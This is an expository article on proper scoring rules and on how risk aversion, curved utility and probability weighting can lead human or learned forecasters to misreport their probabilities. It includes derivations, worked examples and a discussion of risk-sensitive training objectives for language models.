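# When proper scoring rules fail to make a learned system report its real probabilities

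## What a proper scoring rule promises and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster states a probability, say 80% for rain tomorrow, and the formula later computes a score from that number and whether it rained. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can't raise its average score by stating a probability other than the one it actually holds. Meteorologists have graded forecasts with such rules since 1950, and statisticians and machine-learning engineers use them to fit models, so the forecaster is often a program.

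The guarantee is a theorem about forecasters that maximise their expected score, and not all forecasters do. A risk-averse forecaster may prefer the payments it gets from reporting a probability closer to 50%. A forecaster that treats a 1% chance as if it were 5% will carry that distortion into its report. A learned system may not have preferences over scores at all.

A system's *belief* is the probability it acts on, the one that would explain its bets and precautions. Its *report* is the probability it states. A report is honest when it equals the belief. For a yes-or-no event, $p$ denotes the belief and $r$ the report.

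The Brier score, or quadratic score, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.8 for rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same report scores about −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it does not. Higher log scores are better, and the negative of the log score is called the log loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster paid the same amount for any report has no incentive either to lie or to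 tell the truth.

### Where the rules came from

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system" by choosing the forecast that would grade well over the one they thought right. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, repeats an example from Brier and Allen in which the forecast changes with the grading even though the forecaster's opinion about the weather stays the same. The forecaster must give tomorrow's temperature as a single number. The best answer is the most probable temperature if the grade counts exact hits, the median if it averages the absolute errors, and the mean if it takes the root of the mean squared error.

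Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and grade them by squared error, so that lower scores are better. He wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system by using only zeros and ones would soon find that "he is fooling nobody but himself". He illustrated the score with ten real forecasts, made for occasions on which it rained three times out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and always gave rain a probability of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those of the yes-or-no version.

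Brier was thinking about matching forecasts to frequencies. Norton points out that a second literature soon used the same formulas to elicit a person's private beliefs. The computer scientist John McCarthy made an early contribution in 1956. In a letter explaining the old paper, McCarthy (1981) described paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed, with the payments arranged so that he "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". McCarthy added that Gleason had found an error in the case of two possible weathers, and that he had lost interest before understanding it.

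The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in a 1971 paper. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reproduces long passages from the paper's last section, on practical matters. In that section, Savage defines an expert as "a mechanism, possibly with human components", that generates numbers you consider using in place of your own probabilities. A trained model fits this definition.

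### Why 0.8 is the best report for a belief of 0.8

Take a forecaster with a belief of 0.8 that it will rain, graded by the Brier score. If it reports $r$, it expects a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ with probability 0.8 and of $r^2$ with probability 0.2:

$$0.8(1-r)^2 + 0.2r^2 = r^2 - 1.6r + 0.8 = (r-0.8)^2 + 0.16$$

The squared term is zero at $r = 0.8$ and positive everywhere else, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. For any belief $p$, the same algebra gives an expected penalty of $(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty about the event, and no report can remove it. The term $(r-p)^2$ is the added penalty for misreporting, which is very small when the report is close to the belief. When $p = 0.8$, reporting 0.9 raises the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.17, and claiming certainty raises it only to 0.20. A fairly weak distorting force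 can therefore move a report some way from the belief.

Squaring matters because the plain distance between report and outcome can reward a dishonest report. Under that penalty, the same forecaster's expected loss is $0.8(1-r) + 0.2r = 0.8 - 0.6r$, which keeps falling until $r$ reaches 1, so the best report is certainty. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an odder case, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue. By absolute error, a person who gives each colour a probability of zero is off by 1 in total whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives each colour the correct probability of one third is off by 4/3 and so counts as less accurate.

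### The general form

Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has the same structure, and it takes a few lines to derive. Let $S_1(r)$ be the score if the event happens and $S_0(r)$ the score if it does not, with high scores good and both functions smooth. The forecaster expects

$$p\,S_1(r) + (1-p)\,S_0(r).$$

If honesty is to be best for every belief between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression in $r$ must be zero at $r = p$, whatever $p$ is. So $p\,S_1'(p) + (1-p)\,S_0'(p) = 0$ for every $p$. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ shows that $S_1'(p)/(1-p)$ and $-S_0'(p)/p$ are always the same number. Call it $h(p)$. Then

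$$S_1'(r) = (1-r)\,h(r), \qquad S_0'(r) = -r\,h(r).$$

Substituting these expressions into the slope of the expected score gives $(p-r)\,h(r)$. If $h$ is never negative, the expected score does not decrease as the report $r$ rises toward the belief $p$, and does not increase as $r$ rises past it. The rule is strictly proper if, in addition, $h$ is not zero throughout any interval, because within such an interval the forecaster could change its report without changing its expected score.

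Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, credit this derivative form to Shuford and colleagues. Savage derived the same family of rules differently, using the score $G(p)$ that an honest forecaster with belief $p$ expects. By his theorem, a rule is proper exactly when $G$ is convex (it curves upwards) and the two scores are $S_1 = G + (1-r)G'$ and $S_0 = G - rG'$. Differentiating these gives the derivative form, with $h$ equal to the curvature $G''$. Savage called his version of the theorem "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous one.

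Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem gives $h$ a practical meaning. Suppose a builder can cover a site for 70 dollars to avoid 100 dollars of rain damage. Covering pays off on average if the chance of rain is above 0.7, so a forecast does harm when it falls on the wrong side of 0.7. Other decisions have other thresholds. As Levinstein explains the theorem, a proper score averages the losses from all the decisions one might base on a forecast, and $h$ is the weight given to each threshold. The Brier score has $h = 2$ everywhere, so it weights all thresholds equally. The log score has $h(r) = 1/(r(1-r))$, which is 4 at a report of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so it penalizes mistakes near certainty much more heavily.

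### A report is a choice among gambles

Turn the Brier score into a payment by subtracting it from 1. Each report then fixes two amounts, one for rain and one for no rain, and so picks out a gamble. A forecaster with a belief of 0.8 is looking at a menu like this:

| Report | Paid if it rains | Paid if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
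| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A forecaster who chooses by the last column reports 0.8. But the rows also differ in how much the score depends on the weather. A report of 0.5 earns the same score whatever the weather, while a report of 1 earns either the full score or nothing. In *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Carvalho (2015) concludes that because stating a probability amounts to choosing a lottery, any theory of how people choose among lotteries is also a theory of what they will report.

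Savage acknowledged, in a passage that Carvalho quotes, that his assumption "may imply that the person's utility function is linear in money", meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much to the forecaster as the one before. He thought this "presumably tolerable if only moderate sums of money are involved". In the pages that Sono reproduces, he explains that an interviewer wants large stakes so that the expert thinks hard before answering, but that larger stakes also make the expert's numbers depend more on the shape of his utility function and not just on his probabilities. Savage hoped that small or even symbolic payments would solve this problem.

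The theorem also assumes that the payment is the forecaster's only stake in the event and that the report does not influence the event. A geologist who owns shares in an oil well has a stake in whether it strikes oil beyond the payment for his forecast. Savage noted that if the company drills only when the geologist's forecast is favorable, an unfavorable forecast means nobody learns whether there was oil, so the contract cannot pay out as written.

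### The axioms behind the average

The proof for the Brier score weighted the two penalties by 0.8 and 0.2 and added them. Economists call this general way of valuing gambles *expected utility*. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008) describes it as still the leading model of economic choice, despite evidence that people may systematically depart from it.

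John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a chooser values gambles in this way if its preferences meet a few conditions. The chooser can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it considers some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). Most of the controversy is about the other two conditions. The *independence axiom* requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the chooser prefers. The *reduction axiom* requires the chooser to value a gamble played in stages the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances.

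A forecaster can meet all of these conditions and still misreport its probabilities. The axioms imply that it maximizes its expected utility, weighted by its own probabilities, but the proof that honest reporting is optimal assumes that it maximizes its expected score. The two goals can lead to different reports when the forecaster is risk-averse, because its utility is then not linear in the score.

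The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known trouble for independence. Picture an urn with a hundred numbered tickets, from which someone draws one, and four gambles with prizes in dollars:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 1 million | nothing | 5 million |
| C | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
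| D | nothing | nothing | 5 million |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because 10% and 11% feel much the same and five million is a lot more than one. A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, C is identical to A, and D to B. Under independence, the shared part should make no difference, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. No utility function fits the common pattern. With the utility of nothing set at zero, choosing A over B requires $0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m})$, and choosing D over C requires the opposite.

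According to Mongin (2017), Allais intended the paradox as a normative argument, which he developed around a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, and decision theorists began using it as experimental evidence against independence only from the late 1970s. The later use is the relevant one for scoring rules, because a forecaster's report depends on how the forecaster actually chooses, whether or not the choice is defensible.

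In a game that illustrates reduction, you toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, toss a second. You win 100 dollars if both land heads. Under reduction, this game is worth exactly as much as a single draw with a 25% chance of the same prize. Someone who would pay more for the single draw, perhaps because they dislike two rounds of suspense more than one, violates reduction without having made any mistake about the odds.

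*Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) shows how closely the reduction and independence axioms are linked. It uses a two-stage version of independence, called *compound independence*, under which replacing one of the possible second-stage gambles with a better one improves the whole gamble. Compound independence, reduction and continuity together imply expected utility. Either compound independence or reduction without the other is compatible with any preferences over simple one-stage gambles.

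The Allais choices show how. C and D can be played in two stages, with an 11% chance of reaching a second round that offers either a sure million or a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. If a person would take the sure million when offered the second round by itself, compound independence commits her to taking it in the staged game too. If she nevertheless picks D over C when each is a single draw, she treats the staged and unstaged versions differently and so gives up reduction. Another person who would also take the sure million in the second round by itself might treat the two versions as the same and pick the chance of five million in both, which keeps reduction but gives up compound independence.

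Some theories of choice drop independence, and others drop reduction. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, cited experiments in which people systematically violate independence and set out to do the economics of risk without it. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, from the same year, also drops independence but, in its usual form, keeps reduction. It distorts probabilities according to how each outcome ranks against the others, so the weights in the average are no longer the forecaster's probabilities. Segal drops reduction and keeps compound independence, arguing that this is closer to the experimental evidence. The difference matters when designing payments, because a scheme that pays out through its own lottery relies on the forecaster reducing two stages to one.

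### Honesty and calibration

An honest forecaster may not be a calibrated one. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which they said 70%. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is calculated by grouping forecasts by stated probability, finding the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, defines ECE as the expected absolute bias in predictions.

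A forecaster can be honest and badly calibrated. One that believes and reports a 0.8 chance of rain every day has a calibration error of 0.2 if it rains on 60% of days. Brier's paper may contain an example. He sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands, and it rained no more than half the time in any band, even the one from 0.80 to 1.00. He advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. We can't tell from the data whether the forecaster was overstating his beliefs or believed rain was more likely than it was.

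A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without reporting its real probabilities. Suppose it knows that half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half 30%, and can tell which are which, but reports 60% every day. It will rain on 60% of days, so its calibration error is zero, even though it never reports the probability it believes. ECE doesn't detect this, but a proper score does. Honest reports would average a Brier score of 0.15, while reporting 60% every day averages 0.24, which is worse. The 60% reports lack what Gneiting and Raftery call *sharpness*, the concentration of the forecasts. They cite the view that a good forecaster should be as sharp as calibration allows.

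### Three separate questions

The question of whether a scoring rule makes a learned forecaster honest combines three questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

One question is whether the training objective rewards honesty, which is a matter of mathematics. In the simplest case, described by Gneiting and Raftery, a statistician picks a strictly proper score and adjusts a model's parameters to make its average score on past data as high as possible. As the data grow, the estimated parameters tend towards the true ones, if the model has any. The procedure computes the average directly, so the result doesn't depend on any attitude to risk. But the theorem applies to the quantity actually averaged, so an algorithm that reshapes scores before using them may be maximising something improper.

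Another question is whether the trained system's own choices obey the axioms. We can test this much as Allais tested people, by offering the system pairs of gambles and recording which it picks. The results describe its *effective preferences*, meaning the ranking of gambles that best fits what it chooses, or what its training reinforces, whether or not it wants anything. These preferences become important once the system is told how its forecasts will be scored and uses that information to choose what to report.

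The remaining question is whether the system acts on the probability it states. For example, a program might report an 80% chance of rain and also decide whether to cover a building site, where a cover costs 70 dollars and rain would do 100 dollars of damage without one. If the program minimizes expected cost and leaves the site uncovered, it is acting as though the chance of rain were below 70%, so its report does not match its belief. A flawless training objective would not by itself rule this out, since the report and the decision may depend on different parts of what the program learned. Inferring the program's belief from its decision depends on the question about the axioms, because a program drawn to risk might believe the 80% and still leave the site uncovered.

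## A risk-averse forecaster paid by the Brier score

A risk-averse forecaster values each extra dollar less than the one before, so it can prefer to misreport its belief even if it satisfies every expected-utility axiom. In an example from *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), an investor wants to know whether a project will succeed and pays an analyst $100[1-(r-x)^2]$, where $r$ is the reported probability of success and $x$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. A risk-neutral analyst prefers the honest report, but a sufficiently risk-averse one prefers the guaranteed 75.

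We need a utility function to say how much risk aversion is enough. A common choice is exponential utility, $u(z) = -e^{-\theta z}$, where $z$ is the payment and a larger $\theta$ means more risk aversion. If we rescale the payments to run from 0 to 1, the analyst prefers the sure payment once $\theta$ exceeds about 2.3. But the analyst can also report any probability between the true one and the one that guarantees the sure payment, and much weaker risk aversion will move the report part of the way.

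### The best report under curved utility

A forecaster with belief $p$ and utility $u$ chooses $r$ to maximise $p\,u(S_1(r)) + (1-p)\,u(S_0(r))$. At the best report the slope of this expression is zero:

$$p\,u'(S_1)\,S_1' + (1-p)\,u'(S_0)\,S_0' = 0.$$

Every smooth proper rule has $S_1' = (1-r)h$ and $S_0' = -rh$. The weight $h$ cancels wherever it is positive, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u'(S_1(r))}{u'(S_0(r))}.$$

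The left side is the odds the forecaster reports, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds it believes. The last factor is the value of an extra cent if the event happens, divided by its value if the event doesn't. With linear utility this factor is 1, so the forecaster reports the odds it believes.

Suppose the forecaster believes the event's probability is above one half. An honest report under the Brier score then pays more if the event happens than if it doesn't. A risk-averse forecaster values an extra cent less when the payment is already high, so the factor is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the believed odds. The reported odds stay above even, because a report of 0.5 pays the same either way and the factor at that point is exactly 1. A risk-seeking forecaster values an extra cent more when the payment is already high, so the factor is above 1 and the reported probability is higher than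 the believed one.

Even slight risk aversion affects the forecaster's report. A small misreport moves money from the good outcome to the bad one in proportion to its size, while the expected penalty grows with the square of its size.

For a worked number, take $\theta = 2$, a belief of 0.8 and a Brier payment between 0 and 1. The difference $S_1 - S_0$ is $2r-1$, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = 4e^{-2(2r-1)},$$

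which holds at $r \approx 0.67$. The forecaster believes odds of four to one and reports odds of about two to one. Its expected payment drops from 0.84 to 0.82, but the payment in the bad case rises from 0.36 to 0.55. The same calculation for other beliefs, and for a risk seeker with utility $e^{2z}$, gives:

| Belief | Report with utility $-e^{-2z}$ | Report with utility $e^{2z}$ |
|---|---|---|
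| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.999 |

The last row matters for rare dangers. By symmetry, a risk-averse forecaster that believes in a 1% chance of disaster reports nearly 6%.

For risk seekers, a report that satisfies the condition may not maximize expected utility, as Bickel (2007) also warns in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. With utility $e^{3z}$ and a belief of exactly 0.5, the honest report satisfies the condition but gives lower expected utility than any nearby report. The best reports are 0.93 and 0.07, which give equal expected utility.

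### What Winkler and Murphy found, and the general result

In 1970, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy studied how a forecaster's attitude to risk changes their reports under the quadratic score. By Bickel's account, they used quadratic and exponential utility with two possible outcomes, and found that risk-seeking forecasters move their reports towards 0 or 1, while risk-averse forecasters move theirs towards 0.5. In a 1971 follow-up with quadratic utility, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.9 did best by reporting about 0.64.

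Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that a risk-averse forecaster's best report lies strictly between one half and its belief, unless that belief is zero, one half or one. Their theorem covers any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, and any smooth, strictly risk-averse utility function. If one forecaster is more risk-averse than another at every level of payment, it shades its reports further toward one half.

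Risk aversion pulls the forecaster towards the report that pays the same whatever happens. That report is one half when the rule treats the outcomes alike, but it can differ when the rule does not. Suppose the payer adds a fixed bonus of 0.4 whenever it rains. The rule is still strictly proper, but the report that pays the same either way is now 0.3. A forecaster with $\theta = 2$ and a belief of 0.4 then reports about 0.35, which is further from one half than its belief. An outside stake works in the same way. A geologist's shares in an oil well add the same amount to his expected payoff whatever he reports, so they don't distort his reports if his utility is linear, but they do if it is curved.

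With three or more outcomes, the report compresses the belief by moving the ratio between any two unequal probabilities closer to 1. A single probability can still move away from the uniform value. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a forecaster paid by the log score believes three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, but reports about 0.35 for the first, overshooting the uniform value of one third.

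This can mislead someone who acts on the reports. Suppose a project pays off under outcomes 1 and 2 but not under outcome 3. If the same forecaster thinks all three are equally likely, it reports them honestly, and the project appears to have a 67% chance of paying off. If its probabilities are instead 0.67, 0.01 and 0.32, it believes the chance is 68%, but its reports imply only 62%. An investor who trusted the reports would prefer the project in the first case, even though the chance of a payoff is higher in the second.

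Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also warn that shading can hide poor judgment. In experiments where people predicted each other's moves in games, forecasts appeared better calibrated under proper rules than under a linear payment. Proper rules may have made people more careful. Alternatively, the players may have overreacted to recent moves, with risk aversion pulling their exaggerated beliefs back towards the frequencies.

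### Smaller stakes

Savage hoped that small payments would solve the problem, and under exponential utility they do help. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that if a forecaster with risk aversion $\theta$ is paid $a + b\log r$, where $r$ is the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, the reported odds are the believed odds raised to the power $1/(1+\theta b)$. If $\theta b = 1$, a forecaster who believes 0.8 reports 0.67. Cutting $b$ to a tenth of its value raises the report to 0.78.

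Shrinking the payments doesn't help if utility is the square root of the payment. Scaling all the payments then multiplies every expected utility by the same number, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 reports 0.74 whether the top payment is one dollar or a million. Small payments are more likely to work as Savage hoped if utility depends smoothly on the forecaster's total wealth, because they then cover a nearly straight piece of the utility curve. But people in experiments are noticeably risk-averse even over small gambles.

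Bickel is more reassuring about the size of the problem. His unit of money is the gap between the payment for a correct report of certainty and the payment for a uniform report, and he measures risk tolerance as $1/\theta$. At a tolerance of ten units, the shift is under 0.04 in his two-outcome and four-outcome examples, but at one unit it reaches about 0.20. The forecaster in the worked example has a tolerance of two units. Although its penalties are unlimited, the log score usually distorts reports less than the quadratic score.

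### Paying the inverse utility

If the payer knows $u$, it can cancel the curve. It takes a proper score $S$ and pays $u^{-1}(S)$, the amount of money whose utility is $S$. The forecaster's expected utility is then

$$p\,u\big(u^{-1}(S_1(r))\big) + (1-p)\,u\big(u^{-1}(S_0(r))\big) = p\,S_1(r) + (1-p)\,S_0(r),$$

which is highest at $r = p$ because $S$ is proper. Bickel credits this repair to a 1969 paper by Winkler, and Liu and Saona cite a 2010 version by Fang and colleagues. The scores must lie within the range of $u$, so a score may need rescaling first.

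For $\theta = 2$ and a Brier payment $B$ between 0 and 1, a suitable rescaling gives the payment

$$z = -\tfrac12 \ln\!\left[1 - (1-e^{-2})B\right].$$

The adjusted payment still runs from 0 to 1. The sure payment for reporting 0.5 falls from 0.75 to 0.52, while an honest report of 0.8 pays either 0.89 or 0.19, depending on the outcome. The forecaster values that gamble as much as a sure 0.65, so it no longer gains by hedging.

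The repair can also make an improper rule elicit honest reports. Under a payment equal to the probability given to what happened, a forecaster with linear utility does best to claim certainty. If its utility is logarithmic, the utility of that payment is the log score, so the forecaster does best to report its real probabilities.

The payer has to know $u$, which is difficult. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that experimenters usually assume a family of utility functions and fit it to noisy measurements. A wrong guess can reverse the distortion. If the payer uses the formula above on a forecaster whose utility is actually linear, the forecaster reports about 0.965 when their belief is 0.8. The payer could instead leave the payments alone and recover $p$ by inverting the equation for the best report, but this also requires knowing $u$.

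### Which rules are proper for a risk-averse forecaster

Liu and Saona characterise every rule that makes honesty optimal under exponential utility with a known $\theta$. They replace each payment $s$ with $A = e^{-\theta s}$. Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected value of $A$, and for any fixed report that expected value is a straight line in the belief. The forecaster picks the report with the lowest line at its belief. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is a concave curve, $G$, and honesty is optimal if the line for each report $r$ touches the curve at $r$. With $g(r)$ as the slope of that line, the proper rules are exactly

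$$s(r,x) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log\big[G(r) + g(r)(x-r)\big]$$

for some positive concave $G$. This is Savage's theorem turned upside down, with a concave curve touched from above where he had a convex curve touched from below. For the repaired Brier payment, $G(r) = e^{-2} + (1-e^{-2})\,r(1-r)$.

Liu and Saona then ask which rules are proper for every $\theta$ at once, so that the payer needn't know it. Apart from reports of 0 and 1, there are only two kinds. One makes payments that don't depend on the report. The other pays a fixed higher amount when the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. Under either kind, a forecaster with a belief of 0.75 earns the same by reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, so the payer learns at most which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

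The proof starts with the case where $\theta$ grows without bound. The forecaster then comes to care only about the lowest amount a report can pay, so all reports strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same minimum payment. The Brier score fails this condition because a report of 0.5 guarantees 0.75 and a report of 0.8 guarantees only 0.36. If two reports pay the minimum under the same outcome, they must also pay the same amount under the other outcome, or every forecaster would choose the one that pays more. That leaves at most two pairs of payments. With two pairs, the forecaster must switch between them at a belief of exactly one half for every $\theta$, so the two higher amounts must be equal.

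Reports of certainty are an exception because the rule may pay less for a wrong claim of certainty than for any other wrong report. This deters a forecaster with any doubt from claiming certainty, but it does not give a certain forecaster any positive reason to do so. The theorem applies to fixed payments for each report and outcome, so a payer can avoid its result by paying in chances of winning a prize.

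### Risk aversion in a training objective

For a trained system, curved utility can come from the training procedure. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to make outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The usual objective is the average reward, so using the Brier score as the reward still makes honest reporting optimal. This can fail if the objective instead applies a curved function to the reward for each outcome of the event and then averages the results. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) develops algorithms that maximise the expected exponential utility of a system's long-run reward in a random environment. A forecaster trained successfully on such an objective, with Brier rewards and $\theta = 2$, would report 0.67 for events that happen 80% of the time.

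Recent risk-sensitive methods for language models mostly put something else inside the curve. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, modify the training algorithm GRPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{answers}}\, e^{\beta \cdot \text{reward}}\right].$$

The objective is risk-seeking when $\beta$ is positive and risk-averse when it is negative. Positive values were used on mathematics problems, to encourage the model to try unlikely solutions. The inner average runs over the model's answers to one prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains risk-averse models to avoid rare harmful answers. It maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of answers, and the fraction can be adjusted when the model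 is in use. However, it also selects the worst answers separately for each prompt.

Suppose a model trains on many past questions that it can't tell apart, 80% of which resolved yes. Each question has a single fixed outcome, so if the model always answers 0.8, its reward doesn't vary within a question. The curve then has no effect, and the objective is just the average Brier score. A risk-averse objective of either kind can only penalise variation among the answers to a question, so always answering 0.8 remains optimal (leaving aside the usual penalty for drifting from the original model). If the objective took the worst fifth over outcomes instead, the best report would be 0.5.

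The risk-seeking version can be harmful in this setting because it rewards variation between attempts. At $\beta = 4$, a model that always answers 0.8 scores 0.84 on the objective, while one that answers 1 on 80% of attempts and 0 on the rest scores 0.88. The second model scores higher even though it claims certainty every time and gives opposite answers on different attempts.

*CurveRL* (2026) argues that the utility function used in such training reflects the designer's attitude to risk, and that no single function is best for every purpose. The trained model's choices may show a different attitude. A model trained only on average reward could still hedge like the cautious analyst if it has learned to choose as people do.

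## A forecaster who weights probabilities unevenly

The risk-averse forecaster weighted its utilities by its real probabilities and misreported because its utility was curved. A forecaster with linear utility can still misreport if it distorts the probabilities, for example by treating a 1% chance as more than 5% and a 99% chance as 91%. This distortion violates the independence axiom. Under the Brier score, it also makes the forecaster report exactly 0.5 for a wide range of beliefs, which smooth risk aversion can't do.

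### Decision weights

Take a gamble that pays $a$ if an event happens and a smaller amount $b$ if it doesn't. Quiggin's rank-dependent utility values the gamble at

$$w(p)\,u(a) + \big(1-w(p)\big)\,u(b).$$

The weighting function $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as $p$ does. If rain brings the larger payment, it gets the decision weight $w(p)$ and no rain gets $1-w(p)$. If $b$, the payment for no rain, is larger, then no rain gets $w(1-p)$ and rain gets $1-w(1-p)$. The weight on rain therefore depends on which outcome pays the forecaster more. When $w(p)=p$ for every $p$, rain has weight $p$ in both cases and the model reduces to expected utility.

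The forecaster's belief is $p$, the probability that goes into the weighting function. When someone rolls a fair die, the forecaster believes each face has a one-in-six chance, even if it bets as though the chance were higher.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a widely used form for $w$ in 1992:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Their best fit for gambles over gains was $\gamma = 0.61$, which gives a 10% chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 90% chance 0.71. The function overweights small chances and underweights moderate and large ones. For any belief $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $w(p)$ and $w(1-p)$ add up to less than 1. The missing weight goes to whichever outcome is worse, so the forecaster is a pessimist in this sense.

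With more than two outcomes, the weight of an outcome is $w$ applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ applied to the chance of doing better. In gamble B, the 1% chance of getting nothing has a weight of about 0.09. In the choice between C and D, lowering the chance of winning by the same percentage point, from 11% to 10%, reduces the weight of winning by only about 0.01. Expected utility can't explain the common Allais pattern of A over B and D over C, whatever the utilities, but these weights can if getting nothing has a utility of zero and five million dollars has between about 1.05 and 1.47 times the utility of one million.

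### Why the report sticks at one half

Suppose the forecaster has linear utility and receives one minus the Brier score. If it reports more than 0.5, the event is the better-paid outcome, so the forecaster values the report at $w(p)S_1(r) + (1-w(p))S_0(r)$. This is the expected score of someone with a belief of $w(p)$, and its slope is $2(w(p)-r)$. If the forecaster reports less than 0.5, the event is the worse-paid outcome and the slope is $2(1-w(1-p)-r)$. For a pessimist this leaves three possibilities:

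- If $w(p)$ is above one half, the best report is $w(p)$.
- If $1-w(1-p)$ is below one half, the best report is $1-w(1-p)$.
- Otherwise the best report is exactly 0.5.

With $\gamma = 0.61$ the numbers are:

| Belief | Weight on the event if it pays more, $w(p)$ | Weight on the event if it pays less, $1-w(1-p)$ | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
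| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The forecaster reports 0.5 for any belief from about 0.35 to 0.65. If its belief in rain is 0.6, moving the report slightly above 0.5 loses value because rain becomes the higher-scoring outcome and its weight is only 0.47. Moving the report slightly below 0.5 also loses value, because rain becomes the lower-scoring outcome and its weight rises to 0.63. The graph of value against report therefore peaks at a corner at 0.5, and the peak stays there until the slope on one side changes sign, at a belief of about 0.35 or 0.65. Under smoothly curved utility, the peak is rounded and any change in belief shifts it a little.

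Inside that range, the belief cannot be recovered from the report. Even a reader who knows $w$ exactly learns from a report of 0.5 only that the belief was between 0.35 and 0.65. If covering a building site costs 40 dollars and prevents 100 dollars of rain damage, the builder should cover it when the believed probability of rain is 0.64 but not when it is 0.36, yet the forecast is 0.5 in both cases.

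Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) point out in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* that the weights switch under any rule, not just the Brier score, for which some report between 0 and 1 earns the same score whether or not the event happens. They add that a large share of reports in experiments are exactly 0.5, and that it is implausible for so many people to believe the probability is exactly one half. Rank dependence is one possible explanation. Another is that the forecaster compares each score with what it expected, and a shortfall lowers its utility more than an equal surplus raises it. Such a forecaster will also choose the report with the guaranteed score for a range of moderate beliefs.

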